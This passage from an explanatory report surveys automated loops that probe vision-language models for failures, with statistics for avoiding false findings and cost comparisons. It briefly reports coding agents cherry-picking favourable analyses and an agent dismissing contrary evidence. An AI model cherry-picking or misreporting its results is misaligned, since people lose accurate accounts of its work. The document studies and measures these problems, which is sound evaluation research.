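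These scores don't show how often the models fail on five-legged chairs or furry mugs in general, because the filter discards the pictures that Gemini got right. The same 100 hard cases would remain whether Gemini had failed on half of 200 candidates or a twentieth of 2,000. Filtering with Gemini probably makes the test harder for the other models too, to the extent that VLMs share weaknesses.

Gemini passed 52% of the Texture cases and 26% of the Attribute cases, although it had earlier got every surviving candidate wrong and should have scored close to zero on an unchanged test. Corrections by the human reviewers may account for some of this. Gemini may also have answered some questions differently the second time, in which case a single wrong answer was weak evidence of a lasting weakness.

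To check whether the low accuracy came from using generated pictures, Lan and colleagues edited 20 real photographs in the same way as the Attribute pictures. Gemini got six right (30%), close to its 26% on the generated pictures. With only 20 photographs, its true accuracy could easily be 15% or 50%. Both sets went through an image editor, so the comparison can't rule out problems caused by editing.

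SABRE has advantages over the loops that adapt their questions. People check every test that enters the benchmark, and all six models get the same tests, so their results can be compared directly. SABRE can also show unusual objects, such as a chair with five legs, whereas the trained questioner and Tether's teacher are limited to questions about what is already in their pictures.

### Learning to change the picture as well

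In *Differences That Matter*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM, called an auditor, to write both questions and instructions for changing pictures. Given a photograph, the auditor either writes a caption with difficult details added, from which an image generator makes a new picture, or writes instructions for an editing model to alter the photograph. It then writes a question about the result. The system also pairs new pictures with old questions, and old pictures with new questions.

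Training again uses GRPO, but the reward depends on comparing the tested model's answer with those of several other VLMs to the same question about the same picture. The auditor earns a reward of 1 if the other models agree with one another and the tested model's answer differs in meaning. Liu and colleagues assume that a question is probably answerable if the other models agree on the answer, and that the tested model will rarely be right when all the others are wrong.

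This removes the need for a verifier or labelled pictures, but it misses any weakness that all the models share. If every model counts four legs on a five-legged chair, they agree, so there is no reward. Liu and colleagues drew the other models from the same two families as the models they tested, PaliGemma 2 and Gemma 3, which makes shared weaknesses more likely.

The auditor was tested on the 3B version of PaliGemma 2, starting from 20,000 pairs of photographs and questions. The trained auditor produced a confirmed failure in 91.1% of attempts, compared with 21.4% for the same system without training. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 supplied the right answers, and people settled the cases where the two models disagreed.

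The 91.1% isn't comparable with the 47.6% that Jain and colleagues report, because the tested models and pictures differ and the auditor can make the picture harder as well as the question. The auditor's reward also has no term for variety. When Jain and colleagues removed such terms from their questioner's reward, the questioner reached its highest failure rate by repeating itself. Liu and colleagues report more than 20 types of failure, but the success rate doesn't show how evenly the failures are spread among them.

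The most useful finding for a buyer is that PaliGemma 2's 28B version did worse than the 3B version in some areas, including counting, recognising colours and avoiding hallucinations, despite scoring much higher on standard benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues note that editing an existing picture yields fewer test pictures than generating a new one but, as in MAIA's experiments, shows the weakness more clearly.

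## How a loop can reach a false conclusion

A loop can report a weakness that the tested model doesn't have, or describe a real weakness incorrectly. Bad images and misjudged answers can cause either error in any kind of test. A loop adds risks because it tries many hypotheses, chooses images based on earlier results and often stops when the conclusion looks convincing.

### Trying many hypotheses

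Suppose a model fails on 10% of images of every kind. A prober tests 20 failure hypotheses, all of them false, on 10 images each, and keeps any hypothesis with at least 4 failures. Each one has a 1.3% chance of reaching 4 failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − 0.987²⁰, or about 23%. With 100 false hypotheses, it is about 72%.

The prober would then report a failure rate of 40% or more for an ordinary group of images. On average, the model would fail on only about 5 of 50 new images of the same kind.

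Retesting the hypotheses that pass works better than raising the threshold. Requiring 5 failures out of 10 instead of 4 cuts the chance of a false finding among the 20 hypotheses to about 3%, but a real weakness with a 30% failure rate would then pass only 15% of the time, down from 35%. If the threshold stays at 4 and the retest requires at least 10 failures on 50 fresh images, a false hypothesis passes the retest about 2.5% of the time and the real weakness passes it 96% of the time.

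The images that suggested a hypothesis can't also count as evidence for it. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) treats tools such as AdaTest and HiBug2 as sources of candidates, provided that a separate validation follows. A hypothesis refined after looking at the failures also needs new images, as when a prober changes "lemons beside tea" to "lemons beside tea in a glass cup".

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) introduced Slice Finder, an automatic search that limits false findings by setting an allowance for error. Each test uses some of the allowance and each discovery adds to it, so the search can begin without a fixed number of groups to test.

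AI probers that rely on their own judgement can report many false findings without such a limit. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had several such probers look for patterns in the behaviour of generative models, such as an image generator drawing too many cats of one colour. They then tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries. The false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false, was at least 40% for every method and close to 100% for the worst.

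### Choosing images that resemble earlier failures

An adaptive search can find a real weakness but exaggerate how common it is. Suppose a collection has 10,000 pictures of lemons, 500 of them with tea. A classifier fails on half of the pictures with tea and on 2% of the rest, so its overall failure rate on lemons is 4.4%. After a few failures, the search moves towards pictures with tea. If 60 of the next 100 pictures show tea, the classifier will fail on about 31 of the 100. Reporting a 31% failure rate for lemons would overstate the true rate sevenfold.

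Renaming the group "lemons beside tea" helps, but the search may already be drifting towards glass cups or dim light within that group. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a search for difficult cases can't estimate a model's average performance, either overall or on a subgroup. To estimate the group's failure rate, the tester has to draw new images using the description alone, as AdaVision's creators did in their retest.

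### Stopping when the result looks good

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. The 1.3% above is the p-value for 4 failures in 10 images, and it is valid only if the tester decided on 10 images in advance. A tester who checks the p-value after every image and stops when it falls below 5% has many chances to get below 5% by luck. Zhou and colleagues note that if such a tester can keep adding images without limit, they are certain to find an effect that doesn't exist.

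An e-value avoids this problem. It is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if there is no effect, so a large value is evidence of an effect. You can build one by treating the test as a series of bets.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model fails on more than 10% of images of lemons beside tea, and suspects a rate of about 30%. The tester bets $1 and carries the balance forward from image to image. Each failure multiplies the balance by 0.30/0.10, or 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.70/0.90), or 1, so the bet is fair.

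In a fair game, a player who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, a player who always quit at $20 would make a profit on average. The tester can therefore check the total after every image, stop as soon as it reaches $20, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false finding.

Three failures in a row would be enough to reach the $20 target, since they turn $1 into $27. Four failures in 10 images leave $17.90, unless the total reached $20 earlier and ended the test. If the next image is also a failure, the total rises to about $54 and the test ends. If the true failure rate is 30%, the tester will need a little over 20 images on average.

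According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), methods of this kind are the only admissible ones for tests that must remain valid no matter when the tester stops. A method is admissible if no other valid method does at least as well in every case and better in some.

### POPPER's sequence of tests

POPPER, from *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* by Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), gives this kind of test to language-model agents. It takes its name from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. One agent works out something measurable that should hold if there is no effect, and designs a test that could refute it. Another agent runs the test and reports a p-value, *p*, which POPPER converts with the formula

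e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

Here κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false finding.

In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, an immune signal. The published numbers fit a κ of 0.5, which makes each e-value 0.5/√p. The first test had a p-value of 1, which halved the starting value to 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088, which raised the product to 2.67. The third was incomplete and produced no p-value. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047, which brought the final product to 30.78, above the threshold of 10 for an α of 10%. That total is correct only if POPPER counted the third test as a p-value of 1, which is a cautious choice.

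To measure false findings, the team shuffled columns in research datasets so that no real relationships remained. The table shows how often each version still accepted a hypothesis at α = 10%.

| Version | Six research fields | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| POPPER without its relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |

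The relevance check is a language model that rejects tests that are not relevant enough to the main hypothesis. Without it, the calculation is the same but the guarantee no longer holds, because an irrelevant test can have a low p-value for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. The false-finding rate also depends on the agent. POPPER normally ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, its false-finding rate on interleukin-2 rose to 78%.

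A vision loop using POPPER would face the same difficulty. If pedestrians away from crosswalks were smaller in the photographs, the e-value for the hypothesis that the detector relies on crosswalks would grow with every image, even if the detector ignored crosswalks.

### Whether vision loops use such tests

AdaVision, MAIA and SAIA don't use e-values, and none of their stopping rules guarantees a limit on the chance of a false finding.

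Zhou and colleagues built a program that is close to a vision loop. It learns from each result which inputs the tested model is likely to get wrong, and uses this to choose the next ones. It also keeps a single running bet that some sizeable group of inputs has a high failure rate. Most of their experiments use text, but they report similar trends on a collection of bird photographs. Winning the bet shows that a weakness exists, but doesn't give a reliable description of the weakness or its failure rate.

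Their work also shows how a loop can wrongly clear a model. In simulations with a planted weakness, audits with a fixed sampling plan often passed the model because they rarely tested the weak area. The pass was correct for that audit, but a buyer could easily take it to mean that the model was sound.

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) uses betting to test which concepts matter to an image classifier's prediction, but it doesn't search for failures. Madras and colleagues run a full loop with e-values, but the image models they test are generators.

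Their work addresses a problem that a valid stopping rule doesn't solve by itself. If each of 20 false hypotheses has a 5% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. Madras and colleagues use a procedure called eBH, which ranks the hypotheses by e-value and reports the top *k* if

k × (the k-th largest e-value) / K ≥ 1/α

With K = 20 hypotheses and a maximum acceptable false discovery rate of α = 10%, the prober can report a single hypothesis only if its e-value is at least 200. It can report four if each has an e-value of at least 50.

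Each AI prober had half of its queries for exploring and the other half reserved for testing its conclusions. With eBH, this split brought the false discovery rate down to around 10%, but the probers made 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries.

Their own method, DISCO, recovers some of that loss by not requiring the number of hypotheses in advance. But in its standard form, the part that chooses the next hypothesis has no access to the tested model's outputs. It receives only the earlier hypotheses, how often the program has tested each one, and roughly how strong the evidence is. A loop like SAIA depends on looking closely at the images that contradicted its hypothesis, so this restriction would remove much of its advantage. A variant of DISCO allows more access but gives a weaker guarantee, and the team leaves open how to handle hypotheses that change during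 testing.

Telling an agent to be careful does not replace these methods. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that leading coding agents refused to cherry-pick favourable analyses in one setting, but cherry-picked in up to 100% of their analyses in another.

### Confirmation bias and small samples

Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA needs human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions based on too few images. An example in their appendix shows both problems. MAIA generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more strongly than any of its exemplars did. It then wrote a description specific to that picture and stopped without testing whether a more general one would fit.

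*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar tendency in 11 language-model set-ups, using a puzzle from a 1960 psychology experiment. The model sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that follow a hidden rule. It guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers and learns whether they fit. If the model guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12, the answer will be yes even if the real rule is "any increasing numbers". Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake, because those numbers fit the real rule but not the guess.

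Most set-ups mainly proposed numbers that fit their current guess. One version of Qwen3-32B made only about one test that contradicted its guess for every seven that agreed with it. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and set-ups that ran more tests contradicting their guesses tended to find the rule more often.

Testing only cases that fit a hypothesis can show that it is too broad, but not that it is too narrow. If a prober believes that a classifier fails on all lemons beside tea, testing more such images can show that the classifier fails only when the cup is glass. But if the prober believes that only glass cups cause failures, testing more glass cups can't reveal that china cups cause them too. MAIA's underwater description was too narrow in this way. SAIA's self-evaluation offers some protection against this error because half of its pictures leave out the attribute it has named.

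Asking for counterexamples also helps. One prompt in the study told the model to take a property of its last test and try the opposite. Another told it to work out the hidden rule and its complement at the same time. Together, these prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. That average matches the results for the six set-ups that reason at length before answering, but the other five gained much less or did worse.

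Agents can also run the right experiment and then ignore the result. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) gave agents 43 systems with known faults to diagnose. Of the 6,596 experiments the agents ran before settling on a diagnosis, 24.1% could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation, compared with 19.2% of experiments chosen at random. In 91% of sessions, the agent ran at least one such experiment, but only 30% of the diagnoses in those sessions were correct. The evidence usually came early enough to use, since agents ran a median of 16 more experiments after first encountering it.

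*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested agents after reversing the evidence behind the expected answer. The agents followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%, perhaps sometimes because they remembered it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that made synthetic data and concluded from it that no model could exceed 85% accuracy on a task, although an earlier version of the data had produced 100% accuracy. The agent acknowledged that its data might be harder than real data, but dismissed the possibility for irrelevant reasons.

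Confirmation bias seems to depend heavily on the choice of language model. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measured confirmation effects in agents that search for information. The effect was near zero for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, but more than 40 percentage points for two versions of GPT-5.6. Searching is a different task from designing experiments, and nobody seems to have measured this bias in MAIA or SAIA. A developer could do so by counting how many of an agent's experiments could have contradicted its current hypothesis.

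### When a picture changes more than intended

A new prompt or an edit can change several things in an image at once, so a drop in the tested model's score may have nothing to do with the attribute under test. According to the MAIA paper's appendix, the system's image editor had trouble with changes defined by an object's position relative to others, and with unusual changes such as replacing a person with a vase. Its image generator sometimes gave an attribute to the wrong object. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that these errors sometimes led MAIA to a wrong conclusion.

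Li and colleagues tested SAIA with a faulty image generator. In the first experiment, they replaced half of the image prompts with an empty one, which produced unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials and either ignored the pictures or changed its approach, for example by editing a real photograph instead. The team doesn't report how many of the final conclusions were correct. Unrelated pictures are also unusually easy to spot. A mountain is obviously wrong when the prompt was for a tie, but a picture that adds snow and also dims the light may look fine.

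The second experiment simulated a subtler fault, a gender bias in the image generator. SAIA investigated a tie detector that relied on the wearer being a man. Whenever SAIA's prompts mentioned "a person", the researchers replaced those words with "a man" a fixed share of the time and with "a woman" otherwise. They tried shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. SAIA correctly identified the detector's reliance on men at every setting, but it needed more rounds when the generator was biased towards men.

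If every person in the pictures is a man, the tie detector gives them all high scores and there is no evidence that gender is the cause. SAIA could still discover the reliance on gender by explicitly asking for a woman, because the researchers changed only the words "a person". A generator that drew men regardless of the prompt would be a harder test. The experiment also covered only one detector.

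Using more images averages out random differences, but not a difference that always accompanies the attribute being tested. If a generator dims the light whenever it adds snow, 1,000 pairs of pictures will be as misleading as ten. To separate the two effects, the prober needs to test snowy scenes in bright light and clear scenes in dim light. Someone also has to check that the pictures show what the prompt requested. *GH-ESD* warns that a group of images can have a high error rate because the program matched them to the hypothesis wrongly, not because the tested model fails systematically.

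### Checks that share a flaw with the search

A check is circular if the mistake that led to a conclusion can also make that conclusion pass. SAIA's self-evaluation generates new pictures, but it uses Flux, an image generator that is also in the agent's toolkit. A copy of the agent's language model may also write the prompts for the check.

Suppose a generator usually draws teachers in classrooms facing the viewer and teachers elsewhere turned to one side. If the tested model gives higher scores to people who face the viewer, the agent may conclude that the model relies on the classroom setting. New pictures from the same generator will keep supporting that conclusion. An e-value would also grow, because the scores do differ, though not because of the classroom. Madras and colleagues acknowledge a related limit to their guarantee, that a finding may not hold for prompts generated differently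 from the prober's.

Switching to a different language model and a different generator makes a shared mistake less likely, but the old and new models may have learned from similar pictures on the web. Real photographs are a stronger check because they don't contain a generator's biases. In photographs, many teachers outside classrooms also face the camera, so if the classroom itself has no effect, most of the difference in scores between teachers inside and outside classrooms should disappear. CLIP's gap for teachers was smaller on photographs, so the generated pictures may have exaggerated the effect.

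The way people choose the photographs can make the check circular again. Li and colleagues don't mention whether the people who chose the photographs for SAIA's findings had seen the tested model's scores. The check is safer if someone fixes the number of images in advance and selects them without knowing the scores. Using CLIP to retrieve the photographs is also risky when CLIP is the model under test, because images that CLIP misunderstands may never appear in the search results.

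## Depth and cost compared

A company repairing a vision model needs to know how often the model fails on a given kind of image and what causes the failures. Most systems answer only one of these questions. AdaVision finds groups of images on which a model often fails, but it can't test why. SAIA tests causes by comparing images with and without an attribute, but it reports how the model's scores differ, not how often the model is wrong.

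The table compares seven loops. The last column gives the strongest evidence that a loop's findings are true of the tested model.

| Loop | Who proposes | Source of images | Who judges | What changes between rounds | When it stops | Cost | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaVision | A person, with ideas from GPT-3 | Web photographs | The person | The search query and the topic | When the person moves on or runs out of time | 15 to 20 minutes of a trained person's time | ViT-H/14 failed on 28% of new photographs of the topics, against 1.3% for a plain search |
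| Wiles and colleagues' pipeline | A program that captions mistakes | Image generator | A program, using the label in the prompt | The caption, which gets shorter | After one pass | About 15 million images for three findings | 6 of 36 later descriptions also raised the failure rate on real photographs |
| Le Coz and colleagues' grid search | A statistical model | Image generator | A program, using the label in the prompt | The predicted failure rates | When the tester's budget runs out | 60 to 80 hours on one graphics processor | The search found the same worst combinations as a test of the whole grid |
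| MAIA | An agent | ImageNet, a generator and an editor | The agent, from the tested model's scores | Hypotheses and experiments | When the agent is satisfied | $0.65 to $1.16 per neuron | Keeping only the neurons it chose raised a dog classifier's accuracy from 73.1% to 83.7% |
| SAIA | An agent | ImageNet, a generator and an editor | A program that compares scores with predictions | The conclusion | When the conclusion passes the check, or after ten rounds | $0.60 to $1.20 and 20 to 80 minutes per object | Five differences in score reappeared on real photographs |
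| Jain and colleagues' questioner | A trained VLM | Existing photographs | Another VLM | The questioner's parameters | When training ends | One training run per tested model | People agreed with 75% of the judge's verdicts on failures |
| Tether's teacher | A large VLM | 52 existing datasets | The same VLM | A written list of weaknesses | After 300 rounds | 17,811 graded answers | Training on targeted examples raised reading scores from 70.9 to 72.5 |

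### What each search costs

In AdaVision's user study, a round took 15 minutes for the object detector and 20 minutes for the other models. Gao and colleagues paid each user a $25 gift card for a one-hour session, so 20 minutes cost about $8. An engineer paid $100 an hour would cost about $33 for the same 20 minutes.

The 40 users found at least 40 bugs between them in 12 hours of testing with the full tool, an average of at least one every 18 minutes, though several users may have found the same bug.

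The best cost figures for MAIA come from Oikarinen and colleagues, who ran it with GPT-4o because that model was cheaper and better than the original one. Describing 100 neurons cost about $65 in a ResNet-50 and $116 in a ViT-B/16. These totals include second attempts at about 10 ResNet-50 neurons and 20 ViT neurons for which the first run had produced no description. At the same cost per neuron, describing the whole layer they studied in each model would cost about $1,330 for the ResNet-50 (2,048 neurons) and $3,560 for the ViT (3,072 neurons).

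Three free, open vision-language models were also tried for running MAIA, but they failed to write working code and lost track of the images when the prompt was long.

A ten-round SAIA run costs about $3, according to Li and colleagues, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes. At about $0.30 a round, a usual run of two to four rounds costs $0.60 to $1.20 and takes 20 to 80 minutes. This assumes every round costs the same, but later rounds may cost more if the agent has to reread a longer record. The run also needs a graphics card. Li and colleagues used a single RTX 3090, a consumer model from 2020.

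Wiles and colleagues' pipeline used far more images. The published rates imply about 15.4 million for their three main findings, because the team kept generating images until each specific mistake had occurred 20 times. About 96% of these images went to measuring the baseline precisely, using plain prompts such as "a fly" that hardly ever produced the mistake. By contrast, about 1,200 pictures of crayfish in nets were enough to produce 20 chainlink-fence mistakes.

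Searching a grid for conditions with high failure rates takes fewer images than testing every condition. Bayesian optimisation found the worst tenth of Le Coz and colleagues' grid in 300 to 410 tests. At 50 images per test, it used 15,000 to 20,500 images, compared with 51,600 for the whole grid. The generator also made many other images that the program rejected because they didn't match their prompts.

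Jain and colleagues' questioner uses most of its compute in training, before the search begins. Each training attempt runs one VLM to ask, another to answer and a third to verify. At the published rates, the untrained questioner would need about 150 questions to find as many valid failures as the trained one finds in 100. For a tester who wants only a few hundred failures, asking more questions may take less compute than training, although the trained questioner also covers more skills.

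Tether's loop ran longer than it needed to. The teacher added its last new weakness in round 51, and 61% of the graded answers came after that. In hindsight, a rule to stop after 50 rounds without a new weakness would have ended the search at round 101 without missing any.

### Why these costs can't be ranked

The loops produce different kinds of results. A dollar spent on MAIA produces a description of one neuron, which may be unrelated to any mistake the model makes. Eighteen minutes with AdaVision produces a named group of images and at least eight failures. The 15 million images produced precise measurements of mistakes that an AdaVision user would probably never see.

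Testing twice as many objects with AdaVision takes twice as much of a person's time, while a trained questioner can generate more questions at little extra cost. Language model prices change quickly, so the dollar figures for MAIA and SAIA apply only to the models and prices of the time.

Following up the results may cost more than the search. Suppose an agent investigates ten classes at $1 each and half of its conclusions are wrong. If an engineer at $100 an hour spends an hour on each false lead, the false leads cost $500 and the search only $10. An agent that cost five times as much but produced one false lead instead of five would save $360 in total.

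Retesting on fresh images can be much cheaper than pursuing a false lead. Oikarinen and colleagues paid a crowd worker $0.06 to check 15 images, or $0.004 per image. At that price, two people could each check 50 images for $0.40. But these workers misjudged about 13% of images, even when they only had to recognise a clear concept such as a lizard. If they were equally unreliable at judging a model's answers, one worker would report six or seven failures among 50 correct answers. Workers this accurate could confirm a failure rate of 50%, but not one of 5%. For lower rates, the tester needs more careful judges or a way to correct for their errors.

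### Whether more rounds produce better explanations

Oikarinen and colleagues compared MAIA with four methods that don't let an agent choose experiments. They tested how well each method's descriptions predict a neuron's response to all kinds of images, not just the images that activate it most. Crowd workers marked which images matched each description, and the researchers calculated the correlation between those marks and the neuron's activations. A correlation of 1 means the description predicts the activations perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help predict them.

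This measure penalises descriptions that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to all dogs, the description "pugs on sofas" might fit its strongest exemplars but would miss most of the images that activate it.

Having three people check all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for one description would cost about $600. The team instead used 90 images per description. A program chose mostly images likely to affect the correlation, and the calculation corrected for that choice. With two raters per image, testing each description cost $0.72, and testing all 1,000 cost $720.

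| Method | How it describes a neuron | Average correlation | Time for one ResNet-50 layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Finds the listed concept that best fits all its activations | 0.19 | 1 hour |
| CLIP-Dissect | Uses CLIP to match it with a concept | 0.16 | 5 minutes |
| MAIA | Lets an agent run experiments | 0.12 | 255 hours |
| INVERT | Finds the class label that best fits it | 0.12 | 1 hour |
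| Describe-and-Dissect | Uses language models to describe its strongest exemplars | 0.12 | 55 hours |

The 255 hours for MAIA is presumably an extrapolation, since it was run on only 100 neurons per network. MAIA had the lowest average of the five methods on the ResNet-50, though the gap to the next method was sometimes within the margin of error. It came third on the ViT.

Linear Explanations may have had an advantage because in this study it used SigLIP, which the researchers also used to choose the test images and in one of their two ways of combining the ratings. But it also came first on both networks when they combined the ratings the other way.

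Even its score of 0.19 is low, since a correlation of that size accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Rating errors probably lowered all the scores, but a short phrase also seems unable to capture much of what a neuron does.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that MAIA did poorly because it concentrates on a neuron's strongest responses, which makes its descriptions too specific. They also found that description quality varied more from neuron to neuron for methods based on language models. Linear Explanations was the only method in the study designed to fit the whole range of activations. What a method tries to explain may therefore matter more than how many experiments it runs. Working in one pass is not an advantage in itself, since MILAN does so and scored well below MAIA in an automatic version of the test.

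The study doesn't measure the main benefit of experiments, which is to separate attributes that usually appear together. Suppose a detector responds to crosswalks, and nearly every crosswalk in the test photographs has a person crossing it in side view. A description of the crosswalk and a description of the pose would then get similar correlations. An agent could find out which one matters by generating an image of a crosswalk without the pose, but this would barely improve the correlation of its final description.

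Haklay and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, though they studied circuits in language models. Their agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, made about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations matched published ones no better than explanations the same model wrote in one pass from a fixed set of results.

Claude's prior knowledge of the circuits may have hidden an advantage. When the researchers asked it about one of the circuits without giving it any results, it listed the components and what they do. For another, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one.

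But both systems must have used the experimental results as well as memory. The team replaced a growing share of the results for the memorized circuit with scrambled data, and both systems got much worse once the share passed 70%.

A second measure didn't require published explanations. Each system grouped components that appeared to do the same job, and the researchers swapped the weights of pairs of components. If two components do the same job, the swap should hardly change the language model's output. On average, the agent's groups were better than the one-pass system's on two tasks and worse on three. The agent's lack of an advantage is therefore not just a result of comparing its explanations with published ones it might have memorized.

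The fixed experiments may have been good enough, because researchers have studied circuits for years and know which experiments tend to be informative. Someone looking for an unknown failure in a vision model has no comparable set of test images to start from, so choosing the next test well should matter more.

SAIA's results also suggest that an agent's experiments add little on their own. SAIA outperformed a MAIA-style agent because it had to check its conclusion and try again if the check failed. The advantage was modest on the main set of models but clearer on models that needed two attributes together.

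More rounds seem most useful when they can disprove the current explanation. An extra round of SAIA costs about $0.30, which is cheap if the first explanation is incomplete. Another round of looking for higher activations may only make a description narrower.

There is also evidence that experiments help without such a check. In MAIA's own tests, generating images greatly improved its descriptions of CLIP's neurons but made little difference for ResNet-152. Those tests measured how strongly a neuron responds to pictures that fit the description, and MAIA's experiments are designed to maximise that same response. This may be why MAIA fares better in them than in Oikarinen and colleagues' test.

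### People and agents on the same model

None of the studies of AdaVision, MAIA and SAIA compares a person and an agent searching the same model for failures. The closest comparison is between MAIA and human experts who used its tools to describe the same neurons, which is a different task from finding failures. The experts did better on two of the three networks. In AdaVision's exit survey, 84.6% of users said they couldn't have found their bugs with their existing tools, but those didn't include an agent like MAIA, which came out in 2024.

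A fair comparison would give both sides the same model, objects, images and budget, then retest their findings on fresh photographs. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a similar design for AI research. A person or a language model decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent carries them out, so differences in programming skill have little effect on the result.

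TasteVal has eight tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and some involve images. Each run has up to 40 hours on one H100 graphics processor. TasteVal measures how much computing time a researcher needs to reach a given score. If an expert needs 40 hours and a language model reaches the same score in 20, the model is twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. On average, its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The comparison was demanding for the model because Jaffe and Sherburn averaged over its runs but used only the best of at least two experts per task. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind and had been paid to study the relevant research beforehand.

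These results suggest that current models would choose experiments much better than the 2023 and 2024 models used in MAIA and SAIA. But the improvement may reduce costs more than it increases depth. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months.

The tasks are also easier to check than a failure search. TasteVal gives quick feedback, and a higher score on a task is always better. In a failure search, a higher failure rate can mean that the prober keeps finding the same weakness, as Jain and colleagues' questioner did when it wasn't rewarded for variety. An agent looking for failures also has to decide which ones matter.

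Current models seem weaker at that kind of judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

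*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch's grading in an earlier round in October.

Together, the two tests suggest how to divide the work between an agent and a person, though neither involved finding failures in a vision model. The agent can choose and run the experiments, with a check like SAIA's so that it can't stop at its first answer. The person should decide which findings are important, especially if the agent would otherwise be judging its own work.

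### Which loop suits which job

Suppose a carmaker is worried that its vision model will fail on stop signs in snow. A person using a tool like AdaVision can look at real photographs and recognise which mistakes would be dangerous, and 15 minutes may be enough to find a serious weakness. If the worry covers many conditions, such as weather, light and road type, a grid search is better because it shows which combinations nobody has tested. An agent is useful once there is a failure to explain, since it can test, for example, whether the snow itself or the low contrast is responsible.

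Testing 1,000 ImageNet classes with AdaVision for 20 minutes each would take 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work. SAIA would cost about $600 to $1,200 and take two to eight weeks on one graphics card, or less time on several. A cheaper approach is to start with an automatic method, such as HiBug2's search through tagged images, and use SAIA only on the classes that look worst.

*AnyBottle* takes the same approach to naming the concepts inside a model. More rounds of testing make the names more reliable but cost too much for thousands of concepts, so the method first selects the few dozen that matter for the task. At MAIA's prices, naming 40 concepts would cost $26 to $46, compared with $6,500 to $11,600 for 10,000. The paper also recommends that a person check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen but not for thousands.

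Retesting is especially important after a wide sweep. A useless description has about a 2% chance of a predictiveness score of 0.75 or more, so about 20 out of 1,000 useless descriptions would look convincing.

If a shop's classifier often misses vases and nobody knows why, an agent like SAIA is a good first choice. A typical run costs about a dollar and can test explanations the staff haven't thought of. If it concludes that the classifier relies on flowers, the staff should count the classifier's errors on perhaps 50 new photographs of vases with flowers and 50 without, keeping the two sets similar in other ways, such as lighting and vase size. Comparing the counts would show whether flowers affect the classifier's answers or only its scores.
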